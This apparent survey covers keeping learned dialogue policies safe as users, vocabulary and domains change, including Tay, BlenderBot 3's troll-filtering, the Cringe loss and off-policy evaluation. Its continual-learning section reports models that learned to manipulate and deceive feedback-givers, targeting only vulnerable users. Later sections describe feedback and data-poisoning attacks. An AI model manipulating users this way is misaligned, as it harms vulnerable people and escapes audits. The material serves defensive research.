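# Keeping learned language policies safe when users, words and topics change

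## What a learned language policy is and how its environment changes

A learned language policy is a rule, trained by reward, that maps a conversation so far to a system's next move, which may be an utterance, a routing choice or a call to a software tool. Voice assistants, chatbots and coding agents all run on such policies. Developers train them on records of past users, or on people paid to stand in for users, and then release them to a public that keeps changing. New people sign up, slang changes, the company adds functions, and users adapt their habits to the system. These are examples of non-stationarity, meaning change over time in the inputs, rewards, possible actions or user reactions that a policy faces. Non-stationarity is a safety problem as well as a performance problem, because good test results with past users may not hold for later ones.

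### States, actions and rewards

A customer might tell a software company's support chatbot that the program will not open. The *state* is the information the chatbot has at that point, which includes the messages so far and perhaps the customer's account details. The *action* is the chatbot's next move, such as asking for the version number, giving a one-line fix, setting out full instructions or handing the customer to a human. The *reward* is a number that arrives afterwards, say 1 if the customer reports the problem solved and 0 otherwise. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training by reward (reinforcement learning) raises the probability of actions that have earned high rewards.

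The customer's reply produces a new state, and the cycle repeats. The standard mathematical description of this cycle is the Markov decision process. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, lists its five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the transition function mostly describes how customers respond. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything from the past that affects the future. Conversations fit this assumption poorly,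 since the right answer may depend on how much the customer already knows about computers, which a transcript rarely records.

An ordinary decision process is stationary, meaning that $R$ and $P$ never change. To drop that assumption, researchers usually replace the single process with a sequence, $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$, whose members may differ. Papers vary in how much change they allow. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) lets transitions and rewards depend on time but limits how fast they change. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) includes dialogue systems among its motivating cases. It lets the process change only between episodes (for a chatbot, between conversations) and keeps the states, the actions and the starting distribution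 fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) lets almost anything vary, including the action set and what the system can observe.

Language products need the loosest version. A new feature changes the action set all at once, which violates any limit on how fast the environment can change. An influx of new customers changes the starting distribution, which Chandak and colleagues hold constant.

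### Five kinds of change

ChatGPT's usage data show population shift, which is a change in who uses a system or what they use it for. By June 2026, people who mainly write in a language other than English made up over half of ChatGPT's active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's later *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that, among users who gave their age, people over 35 are sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country, with rises of more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all usage by mid-2025. These figures measure usage, so they don't show whether ChatGPT served the new users any worse.

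Vocabulary changes even when the users stay the same. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 dated Korean neologisms and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's training cutoff. On average, the commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the earlier words and 11.1% of the later ones. With one example sentence, the score on later words rose to 31.2%. When the models chose from four options to fill a gap in a sentence, they scored 83.3% on later words. A chatbot therefore has a fair chance of handling an unfamiliar word in a full complaint, but a much poorer one when the customer types only the word.

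**Domains and actions.** OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT messages devoted to multimedia rose to 7.8% after it released a new image feature in April 2026. A new function changes what the policy can do and, soon afterwards, what people ask of it. Users also branch out on their own. Six months after signing up, the people in OpenAI's sample had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants moved over time towards health and mental health, where a bad answer does more harm. An action can also keep its name while its effect changes. Run and Ding give the example of a software tool whose interface changes, so that a call the agent learned from old records no longer does what it did.

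**What users reward.** Users may come to judge the same answer to the same request differently. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that most alignment methods treat some set of preferences as a fixed target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) instead replaces the single reward function with a family $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences at that moment. The same exchange can then score well under a user's old preferences and badly under the new ones. This raises the awkward question of which score a designer ought to maximise, especially if the system helped change the user's preferences.

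**A policy can change its own environment.** ChatGPT has measurably altered how some people talk. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often speakers in unscripted podcasts used words that ChatGPT overuses. In science and technology shows, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level between 13 and 18 months after the chatbot's release, then fell below that level as newer models arrived and the word became known as a sign of AI-written text. The expected level is an estimate of how often people would have used the word without ChatGPT. The paper also reports an experiment with 496 people that needed no such estimate. After a short game with a chatbot and a distracting task, participants used the chatbot's word for a thing 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

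Users also form habits in how they phrase requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the chat logs of 7,955 people and found that these habits form within three to five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began varying their phrasing again. They chose to switch, so curiosity may explain part of the change, but a developer who replaces a policy should still expect inputs that differ from those in the old logs.

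*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds this loop to the formalism by making both $R$ and $P$ depend on the deployed policy. It proves that repeated retraining, with some regularisation, converges if the environment responds smoothly enough. The resulting policy is the best response to the data it generates, but it may not be the best policy the developer could have deployed, because a different policy would have changed users differently.

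### Going stale and learning the wrong thing

If a developer freezes a policy after release, its behaviour stays the same while the world changes, and the policy becomes outdated. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) measured this cleanly in comment-moderation classifiers from the years before chatbots. Two of them lost 0.227 and 0.284 points of F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, within six months of evaluation data. Today's models start from far broader training, but the cutoff gap that Kim and colleagues measured in 2026 is a milder form of the same problem.

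A system's behaviour can now change even when its weights are frozen, because many current systems add notes, retrieved documents or past conversations to the model's input. Run and Ding observe that this context can itself go out of date. A note about how to fix version 3 of a program is harmful once the customer has version 4. By their test, an item of any age is worth keeping if it improves the system's current decisions, because an old situation sometimes returns.

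The other option is continual learning, in which training continues after release, in frequent batches or after each interaction. This lets the policy adapt to change, but it can also teach the policy harmful behavior. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real users. It does show why good average behavior is weak evidence of safety, since an audit that samples ordinary users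 would mostly cover conversations in which the model behaves well. Training on new material can also erase earlier skills, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Experts, novices and a misleading tie

Users disagree about what a good answer looks like. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, inferred the preferences of 5,000 people from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. They found that 36.0% wanted concise answers and 49.9% wanted expansive ones. They also found that 59.8% wanted expert knowledge and 24.1% wanted something a beginner could follow.

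Suppose the support chatbot has two styles, terse and full. Terse answers solve the problem for 90% of experts and 40% of novices. Full answers solve it for 70% of both. (The numbers are illustrative.) At first, experts make up 80% of customers, so terse answers have a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Then the product becomes popular and the experts' share drops to 40%. Terse answers now have a success rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60.

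| Style | Experts | Novices | 80% experts | 40% experts | Both periods pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Full | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Terse answers stop being the better style once experts fall below 60% of customers. An analyst who pools equal numbers of conversations from the two periods will miss this change, because the pooled log shows a success rate of 0.70 for both styles and so gives no reason to switch. Meanwhile, terse answers produce ten fewer successes per hundred conversations than the other style would. Collecting more data in the same proportions only makes the analyst more confident that the two styles are equally good.

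No individual customer's needs have changed in this example. If the state recorded expertise, this would be what Tomashevskiy calls covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the link from input to outcome stays the same. A policy with access to that information would give experts terse answers and novices full ones, scoring 0.86 in the first period and 0.78 in the second without retraining. Its average would still fall because novices are harder to help, so a falling average alone does not prove that a policy has become the wrong one. But the transcript does not show expertise, so the change looks like concept drift, because the same request and the same answer now lead to a worse result.

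Chandak and colleagues break the tie by estimating how each candidate policy would have done in each past period, fitting a curve through each policy's estimates and choosing the policy with the best forecast. With two periods and a straight line, the forecast for terse answers is 2 × 0.60 − 0.80 = 0.40. The older score is subtracted because good results followed by worse ones are evidence of decline. The forecast of 0.40 would be right if the experts vanished and too pessimistic if their share settled at 40%, but either way the chatbot should switch to full answers. The method assumes that change is smooth and comes from outside the system, so it doesn't account for a sudden product launch or a policy that changes its own users. Chandak and colleagues tested it on three simulated problems.

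### Exploration and who pays for it

To know how both styles perform, as assumed in the table above, the company has to use both on real customers. Exploration means trying actions other than the one currently thought best, to learn their effect. Without it, the company would see terse answers fall from 0.80 to 0.60 but could not tell whether full answers would do better or whether customers' problems had become harder.

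In the first period, giving full answers to a random tenth of customers means ten fewer successes in every 1,000 conversations, because 100 people get a style that works 70% of the time instead of one that works 80% of the time. Novices in this group do better than they otherwise would, while the experts' success rate drops from 90% to 70%. None of these customers agreed to take part. With a support chatbot, the result is some irritation, which most companies would probably accept, but a chatbot that tries out an unusual reply on someone asking about a medicine dose could harm them.

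Safe exploration keeps the trials within limits on the harm or disruption they may cause. The common formal version, which Tomashevskiy sets out, adds a cost $c_t$ to each step and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is the most harm the designer will accept. For the chatbot, the cost might be 1 whenever a customer gives up in frustration. The limit holds on average, so a policy can respect it while one small group bears nearly all the harm. It can also expire. Tomashevskiy's example is a self-driving car with a 40-mile-an-hour limit that engineers chose under test conditions: dangerously slow on a motorway and far too fast off-road. A chatbot's limits have the same weakness if the designer chose them when four customers in five were experts.

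### Judging a new policy from old logs

Trying a policy on live users is on-policy learning, in which the data come from the policy under study. Off-policy methods work with data from an earlier or different policy, and off-policy evaluation is the attempt to estimate from old logs how a new policy would perform before anyone releases it. The basic tool is importance weighting. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the log and $\pi$ is the new one, the estimated value of $\pi$ over $n$ logged actions is

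$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

The estimate is the average of the rewards after each is multiplied by the new policy's probability of taking that action and divided by the old policy's probability. Actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one count for more.

Suppose the old chatbot gave full answers at random 10% of the time, and the company wants to know what would happen if it always gave them. Each full answer in the log gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, and each terse answer gets a weight of 0. In 1,000 conversations, about 100 customers received full answers and about 70 of those succeeded, so the estimated success rate is 70 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.70. This estimate is correct on average, but it depends on only about 100 customers, and the weight multiplies any chance variation in their outcomes by ten. The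 standard error is about 0.08, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 0.86. Success rates of 0.60 and 0.80 for terse answers would both fall within that range, so in either case the company couldn't tell from the log whether full answers work better. Running the new policy on 1,000 live customers would give a standard error below 0.015. The company would need about 31 times as many logged conversations to get the same precision.

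Long conversations make this much worse because the ratios multiply from step to step. If the new policy always makes four particular choices in a row, each of which the old policy made 10% of the time, a conversation containing all four gets a weight of 10,000.

Importance weighting also corrects only for the difference between the policies, not for a difference between the users. With enough data, applying it to the pooled log from both periods gives an accurate estimate for the mix of users in that log, which no longer matches the current users.

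### Learning from logs, and what has changed since

Although these estimates are noisy, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, advised that production systems that translate, summarise or converse should store user ratings, clean them and train offline rather than learn live. Some user feedback is hostile, inappropriate or unrepresentative. Even honest feedback can mislead, because a single rating does not show which words led to it. A system that updates itself directly on such feedback can get worse before anyone notices.

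Production systems always show users the most likely output, to avoid showing second-best ones, so they never explore alternatives. The log then contains no feedback on those alternatives, and no weighting can recover it. Kreutzer and colleagues cite impossibility results for learning from logs without exploration, but they also describe partial workarounds. Different outputs share words, so a translation system can learn something about sentences it never showed. A developer can also train a second model to predict ratings and use it to score outputs missing from the log. In translation, a few hundred ratings were enough to train a useful predictor, though Kreutzer and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured the bias it might introduce.

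The ratings were noisy. Agreement between people rating translations reached only 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.39 when they compared pairs. In one set of e-commerce logs, the noise prevented learning. The case for caution was strong, but it relied more on known failures and simulations than on any direct comparison of live and offline learning with the same users. The remedies had mostly been tried on translation and on turning questions into database queries.

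Kreutzer and colleagues were mainly thinking of ratings, clicks and corrections, but current language models can also use complaints written in plain words. Jin and colleagues, working at Meta, found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat were second attempts that carried some feedback on the previous answer. They had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answers using this feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Training with simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematics raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. It was still essential to filter out bad feedback.

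This was still learning from logs. The WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, well over a year before the paper appeared. Meta's team also replaced ChatGPT's replies with answers from a smaller model, so the users' complaints were about replies no longer in the training data. Jin and colleagues also expect people to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it, which would make the feedback itself non-stationary. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), also based on logged conversations, addresses a problem that the older work barely touched: one user's correction may call for a lasting change in some situations and no change in others, as when an expert's "Be briefer" is good advice for answering experts but not necessarily other users.

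Companies have moved closer to live learning than Kreutzer and colleagues recommended. Amazon has tested controlled updates to Alexa's request routing on live traffic, and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has retrained its coding agent every few hours. Retraining every few hours still leaves time to check an update before it reaches everyone, unlike learning after every message.

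## Tay and BlenderBot 3: chatbots taught by the public

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it posted offensive messages. Tay became the standard example of a chatbot corrupted by its users, although Microsoft did not explain how, or how much, the bot learned from them. Six years later Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website, collected hundreds of thousands of conversations and published a detailed account of how it chose which users to learn from.

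### What Microsoft disclosed about Tay

Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, published the company's account in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), two days after the launch. Microsoft had built filters into Tay and tested it with selected groups of users. When those tests went well, the company moved to Twitter to reach far more people, expecting more conversation to improve the system. Within 24 hours, some users coordinated an attack on a weakness Microsoft had overlooked, and Microsoft took Tay offline. Tay was online for 16 hours, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), and posted more than 96,000 tweets in that time, according to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*.

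Tay faced a population shift on its first day, because some people on Twitter were trying to break it, unlike the people in Microsoft's tests. Microsoft's experience with Xiaoice, a similar bot in China that was talking to 15 million people according to Fortune (2016), did not carry over to the new audience either.

Little is public about how Tay learned. Fortune's launch report, drawing on Microsoft's announcement, says that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. After the shutdown, a spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed users who had worked together to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". According to eWeek, Tay first parroted users, then generated offensive remarks of its own.

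At least three mechanisms would fit these statements. Tay may have repeated what people told it to say, which requires no learning. It may have drawn on stored conversations when composing later replies, with its weights unchanged. Or Microsoft's system may have retrained on the day's tweets. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* assumes something like the last of these, since it lists Tay as a case of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Microsoft's account neither confirms nor excludes that. The mechanism matters for preventing a repeat. A bot that only repeats what users say needs a better check on what it posts. If it also retrains on their messages, it needs a check on what it learns from too, and deleting the offensive tweets would not undo the training.

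### BlenderBot 3 and its users

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. It had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and kept notes on what each user had said. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes the chatbot as an agent that "continually learns", but adds in a footnote that Meta would retrain it in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". A hostile user could therefore influence the notes and the rest of that conversation, but could not immediately change the weights.

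While the bot was live, a safety classifier (a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text) and a keyword list checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either check flagged a problem, the bot changed the subject. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and could pick a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate".

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report collecting more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, which they used to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. About 70% of participants held ordinary conversations, and the other 30% were adversarial or toxic.

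That 30% depends on the cut-off used. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. Of the 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks, which they analysed in detail, 26% were adversarial by this rule. Lowering the cut-off to 2% raises the figure to 42%, and lowering it to 1% raises it to 47%. The split is useful for comparing rough groups, but it does not identify individual trolls.

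Paid crowdworkers judged 0.6% of the bot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's replies, so at those rates they accounted for about 62% of the inappropriate replies. The crowdworkers judged users' messages inappropriate much more often, at 4.8% in standard conversations and 23% in adversarial ones.

Before releasing BlenderBot 3, Meta ran a small trial with users recruited through advertisements. Their conversations were much less adversarial than those after the release and set off the safety classifier less often. Press coverage and social media then brought in people who wanted to argue about politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. As with Tay, the test users were not representative of the users who came after the launch.

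### Deciding whom to believe

A troll may give a thumbs up because the bot said something vile. To check how far they could trust the ratings, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge rated replies, with three workers per reply, and took the majority verdict.

| User's mark on the reply | Judged good, all conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
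| No mark | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| "Nonsensical" | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| "Inappropriate" | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| "Off topic" | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Crowdworkers thus rated as good 45.8% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. Trolling explains only a little of this, because the figure was still 44.0% in standard conversations. Some users may have pressed the wrong button, and others may have been offended by replies that the crowdworkers found harmless. The crowdworkers' judgments, each a majority vote of three, could also be wrong.

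The flags also missed most of the replies they were meant to catch. If the rate at which crowdworkers judged replies inappropriate holds across the 2.76 million replies in the sample, about 30,000 were inappropriate. Users flagged 2,272 replies as inappropriate, and crowdworkers judged about 1,200 of those to be bad for any reason, so the flag caught at most about 4% of the inappropriate replies.

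Xu and colleagues next trained a reward model, a rating predictor of the kind that Kreutzer and colleagues described, and used it to label every logged reply good or bad. They compared several sources of training data by testing each version on replies about which all three crowdworkers agreed. The reward model was right 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 ratings from the public, and 88.8% of the time when trained on 22,928 crowdworker judgements. Adding filtered public ratings to the crowdworkers' judgements raised this only to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, since other crowdworkers labelled the test replies, but it suggests that the public contributed mainly the conversations and that the system learned which replies were good mostly from paid judges.

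The filter for the public's ratings came from a companion study by Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. It relies on trolls' tendency to be repeat offenders. A developer divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and has it predict the labels in the part left out. After doing this for every part, the developer counts how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions and discards everything from users who disagree too often. A stricter version also drops any of the remaining users' labels that conflict with the predictions.

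Ju and colleagues tested this by training a model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Half of the simulated users were honest "helpers" and half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. The error rate was 31% with ordinary training and 12% with the stricter filter. Removing every false label with perfect knowledge would have lowered it to 8%. When all users were honest, the filter raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

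The filter failed against simulated trolls who posted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all safe. The error rate was 21% with ordinary training and 28% with the filter. No method that Ju and colleagues tried did better than ordinary training in this case. They suggest that part of the problem was that the training data had no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so nothing in it contradicted the trolls' labels. Each experiment used only about 200 messages from roughly 20 simulated users, so the exact percentages matter less than the type of troll that got through.

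The method has another drawback when the user population changes, because it treats persistent disagreement with the majority as a sign of bad faith. Newcomers with a different dialect, or different ideas of what is rude, may also disagree persistently. Discarding their data would leave the policy fitted to earlier users.

### The Cringe loss, step by step

After the reward model has labelled the replies, the developer still has to train on the bad ones. A language model normally learns by imitating examples, but a bad reply shows what to avoid without showing what to write instead. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training loss that gets an alternative from the model itself.

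A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a score $s$ and turning the scores into probabilities. For good replies, training raises the probability of each token in the reply, as usual. For each token $x^-$ of a bad reply, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation and the reply up to that point and scores every possible next token.
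2. The procedure takes the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, leaving out $x^-$.
3. It draws one of these at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, and treats it as the better choice. Call its score $s^+$.
4. It compares $s^+$ with the bad token's score, $s^-$, and computes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{Cr} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

Training reduces this loss by lowering $s^-$ and raising $s^+$. Suppose a rude reply begins "You are stupid". After "You are", the model gives "stupid" a score of 3, and the procedure draws "right", which has a score of 1. The loss is log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to about 0.13, and the size of the gradient on each score falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The method therefore changes the scores much less once the bad token no longer has the higher score.

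The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{Cr}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary loss on good replies and $\alpha$ sets how much the bad replies count. After a round of training, the model writes new replies to the old conversations, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the developer adds them to the training data for another round. The developer needs these new replies because a retrained model makes mistakes that the old logs do not contain.

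In a test on toxic prompts, Adolphs and colleagues raised the share of safe replies from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round of training and to 99.9% after more. The same classifier had labelled the training data and scored these replies, but a separate toxicity detector gave similar results.

Kreutzer and colleagues had pointed out that a rating of a whole reply doesn't show which words were at fault, and this method has the same problem. In the example, the loss also penalises "You" and "are". The method also depends entirely on the labels. If a troll marks a helpful answer as bad and the label gets past the filters, the same four steps train the model to avoid that answer. Adolphs and colleagues state that their experiments assume honest labels.

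### From 85.3% to 94.4%

Xu and colleagues first compared training methods on a smaller BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters. Applying the Cringe loss directly to the public's ratings raised the share of replies that the reward model scored as good from 83.3% to 85.1%. Using the reward model to label the logged replies raised it to 90.4%. This measure is partly circular because the same reward model produced both the training labels and the scores.

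These gains did not make the small model safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model measured many qualities besides safety and that some of the replies it approved were unsafe. They raised the share to 99.6% by adding examples in which the bot politely changed the subject after an unsafe message. They also added negative examples in which it did so for no reason, because without them the bot changed the subject too often.

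For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, the team labelled replies with the reward model and an updated safety classifier, and ignored positive examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. They then ran three rounds of Cringe training. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original model's replies to be good, and this share rose to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. The share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

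The improvement is probably real. Crowdworkers made these judgements, so the judgements are not circular in the way the small-model scores were. Public users also rated the new model higher when Meta put it online. Over 957 conversations, they gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old model, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

But the crowdworkers' comparison used 213 logged conversations that the team had selected for their safe contexts. It shows that BlenderBot 3x gave better answers to well-behaved users, but provides little evidence of how it handled hostile ones. The training data and the test conversations also came from the same deployment. All three rounds used one set of logs, so although the model changed between rounds, they amount to a single update from one period's users.

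Testing the filter would require hostile users who change their tactics in response to it. The trolls of 2022 had little chance to do that because BlenderBot was retrained in batches. Anyone trying to corrupt it would have waited months to see any effect, and the team could inspect the data in the meantime. That delay is a safeguard, but it also means nobody learned how well the filter would have worked without it. Ju and colleagues say they did not study whether errors would build up or correct themselves over repeated cycles of learning.

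### Have later filters closed the gap?

Since then, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) has shown that one ordinary user, using only prompts and ratings, could shift what a model says after it trains on feedback. The effect was strong when 7-billion-parameter models answered multiple-choice questions, and much weaker for invented facts in open answers. It depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings rather than their share of the data, so a company cannot count on a large majority of honest ratings to outweigh them. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check before release could miss the shift. Hillel and colleagues did not test any filter against the attack.

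Many filters now in use have a different purpose. When Jin and colleagues trained on WildChat conversations, they dropped users with fewer than three conversations or more than 100, and had a language model select users who gave meaningful feedback. These rules remove automated traffic and uninformative users, but they were not a defence against someone who wants to be included. The team also excluded all non-English prompts, which would be a serious omission for a product with a growing share of users writing in other languages. Approval is not a reliable sign of a good conversation either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that user messages linked to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones.

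Other proposals look for hostile raters by their behaviour. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for sudden jumps in ratings from one region, or for feedback that arrives at regular intervals. This might expose a crude script or a rush of users like the one that hit Tay, but a patient group could avoid both patterns. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust value for each rater along with the reward. Consistent raters gain influence and erratic ones lose it. A rater who is reliably wrong gets a negative value, so the system reverses that person's preferences and learns from them. This suits a small panel whose members rate many examples, but most users of a public chatbot rate little or nothing (69% of BlenderBot's users gave no feedback at all). A rater who is honest on every topic but one would also earn a high trust value.

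Filters that examine content do not look much stronger. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned training examples with 5,040 harmless ones and ran several detectors on them, including a language model used as a judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed most of them.

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, by Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), comes closest to a test with changing tactics. They trained small language models on a stream of factual claims, about 30% of which were lies, and screened the claims with several checks before training. One check was a language model that judged each claim. A 14-billion-parameter judge let through only 5.9% of the lies about facts that the learning model already knew. But it also rejected every true new fact that came without a source, and 70% of the genuine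 updates to known facts even when a trusted source supported them.

A further check held back claims that contradicted the model's original beliefs. It stopped 77% of the lies about known facts, but also 75% of the genuine updates. This is a serious failure for a system whose world keeps changing, and it arises because a model may be unable to distinguish a lie from a genuine update when both are new to it. Metales and Grabenheinrich also simulated an attacker who had access to the model and submitted only lies that would pass this check. The share of submitted lies that got past both checks then rose from 2.6% to 11.5%.

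They had more success with a rule that accepted a contradictory claim if a trusted source confirmed it, as long as nobody could tamper with the sources. When the attacker planted false sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, adding the rule let through more lies than using a simulated judge alone. Of every 1,000 claims the model trained on, 65 were lies with the rule and 41 without it.

These experiments used synthetic claims, small models and an attacker program that followed a fixed rule. None of this later work retrains a public chatbot several times while real users probe its defences, so the gap that BlenderBot 3x left remains. For facts that change often, Metales and Grabenheinrich advise against training on users' claims. They recommend keeping such facts in a searchable store outside the model, where a developer can trace and delete a false entry, although it can still mislead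 users until someone finds it.

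## Dialogue policies that must learn new domains

Meta's retraining changed which replies BlenderBot preferred but gave it no new kinds of action, because it could already write any sentence. A company might launch a booking assistant that finds hotels, then add trains, and later taxis. Each addition, however, gives the policy new actions, such as booking a seat, and new facts to track, such as a departure time. Engineers call each of these subjects a domain, and the details a user can specify within it, such as area or price, slots.

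Training a dialogue policy only on a new domain tends to make it much worse at the old ones. Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, measured this in a language model that learned 37 domains one after another from example dialogues, without rewards. By the end, the model recognised what users wanted only 4% of the time, averaged over all the domains. Mixing stored examples from earlier domains into training raised this to 81%, and giving each domain its own small add-on network raised it to 90%. A model trained on all 37 domains at once reached 95%.

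In *Dynamic Dialogue Policy for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Geishauser, van Niekerk and colleagues studied continual learning for dialogue policies that learn from rewards, which they believed nobody had addressed before. Their dynamic dialogue policy transformer (DDPT) can learn new domains without getting larger. *TaSL* (2024) applies continual learning to a different component, the tracker that records what the user has asked for. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) still describes retraining on substantial new data as the typical way to add a domain.

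### Describing a new domain in words

A conventional dialogue policy reads a row of numbers in which every position has a fixed meaning, such as whether the user has named an area for the hotel. Adding a train domain requires extra positions, and the network weights for them start out random. DDPT instead receives each piece of information as a short description paired with a value. "User goal hotel area" has the value 1 if the user has mentioned an area and 0 otherwise. Another description covers the number of hotels in the database that match the request.

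RoBERTa, a language model trained on general text, turns each description into a vector. The vector for a train's destination should resemble the one for a taxi's destination, so a policy can reuse some of what it learned about taxis when it handles trains. RoBERTa's weights stay frozen, so training on later domains cannot overwrite them. To keep the input manageable as domains accumulate, the network ignores information about any domain the user has not yet mentioned in the conversation.

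The policy builds its reply from triples of domain, intent and slot. For example, (train, request, destination) means asking where the user wants to go. The policy picks a domain, then an intent that is possible in that domain, then a slot, and repeats this until it picks "stop". For each choice, it compares its output vector with the vectors for the candidates' names and gives closer matches higher probabilities. A new action therefore needs only a name. Current language-model agents learn about new software tools in a similar way, from written descriptions. The method works only if the names are informative, so a slot called "field 7" would not help the policy decide when to choose it.

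### The domain gate

Matching names has a weakness, because training has already made the old domains likely choices. A policy that has only ever discussed hotels may answer a question about trains by talking about hotels. Geishauser and colleagues therefore added a domain gate, which first estimates the probability $p$ that the next action should concern something the user is talking about in the current turn. If $D$ is the set of domains the user is talking about, the probability of choosing a domain $d$ in that set is

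$$P(d) = p \cdot \frac{e^{\,o \cdot b_d}}{\sum_{d' \in D} e^{\,o \cdot b_{d'}}}$$

where $o$ is the policy's output vector and $b_d$ is the vector for the domain's name. The remaining probability, $1 - p$, goes to all the other domains in the same manner.

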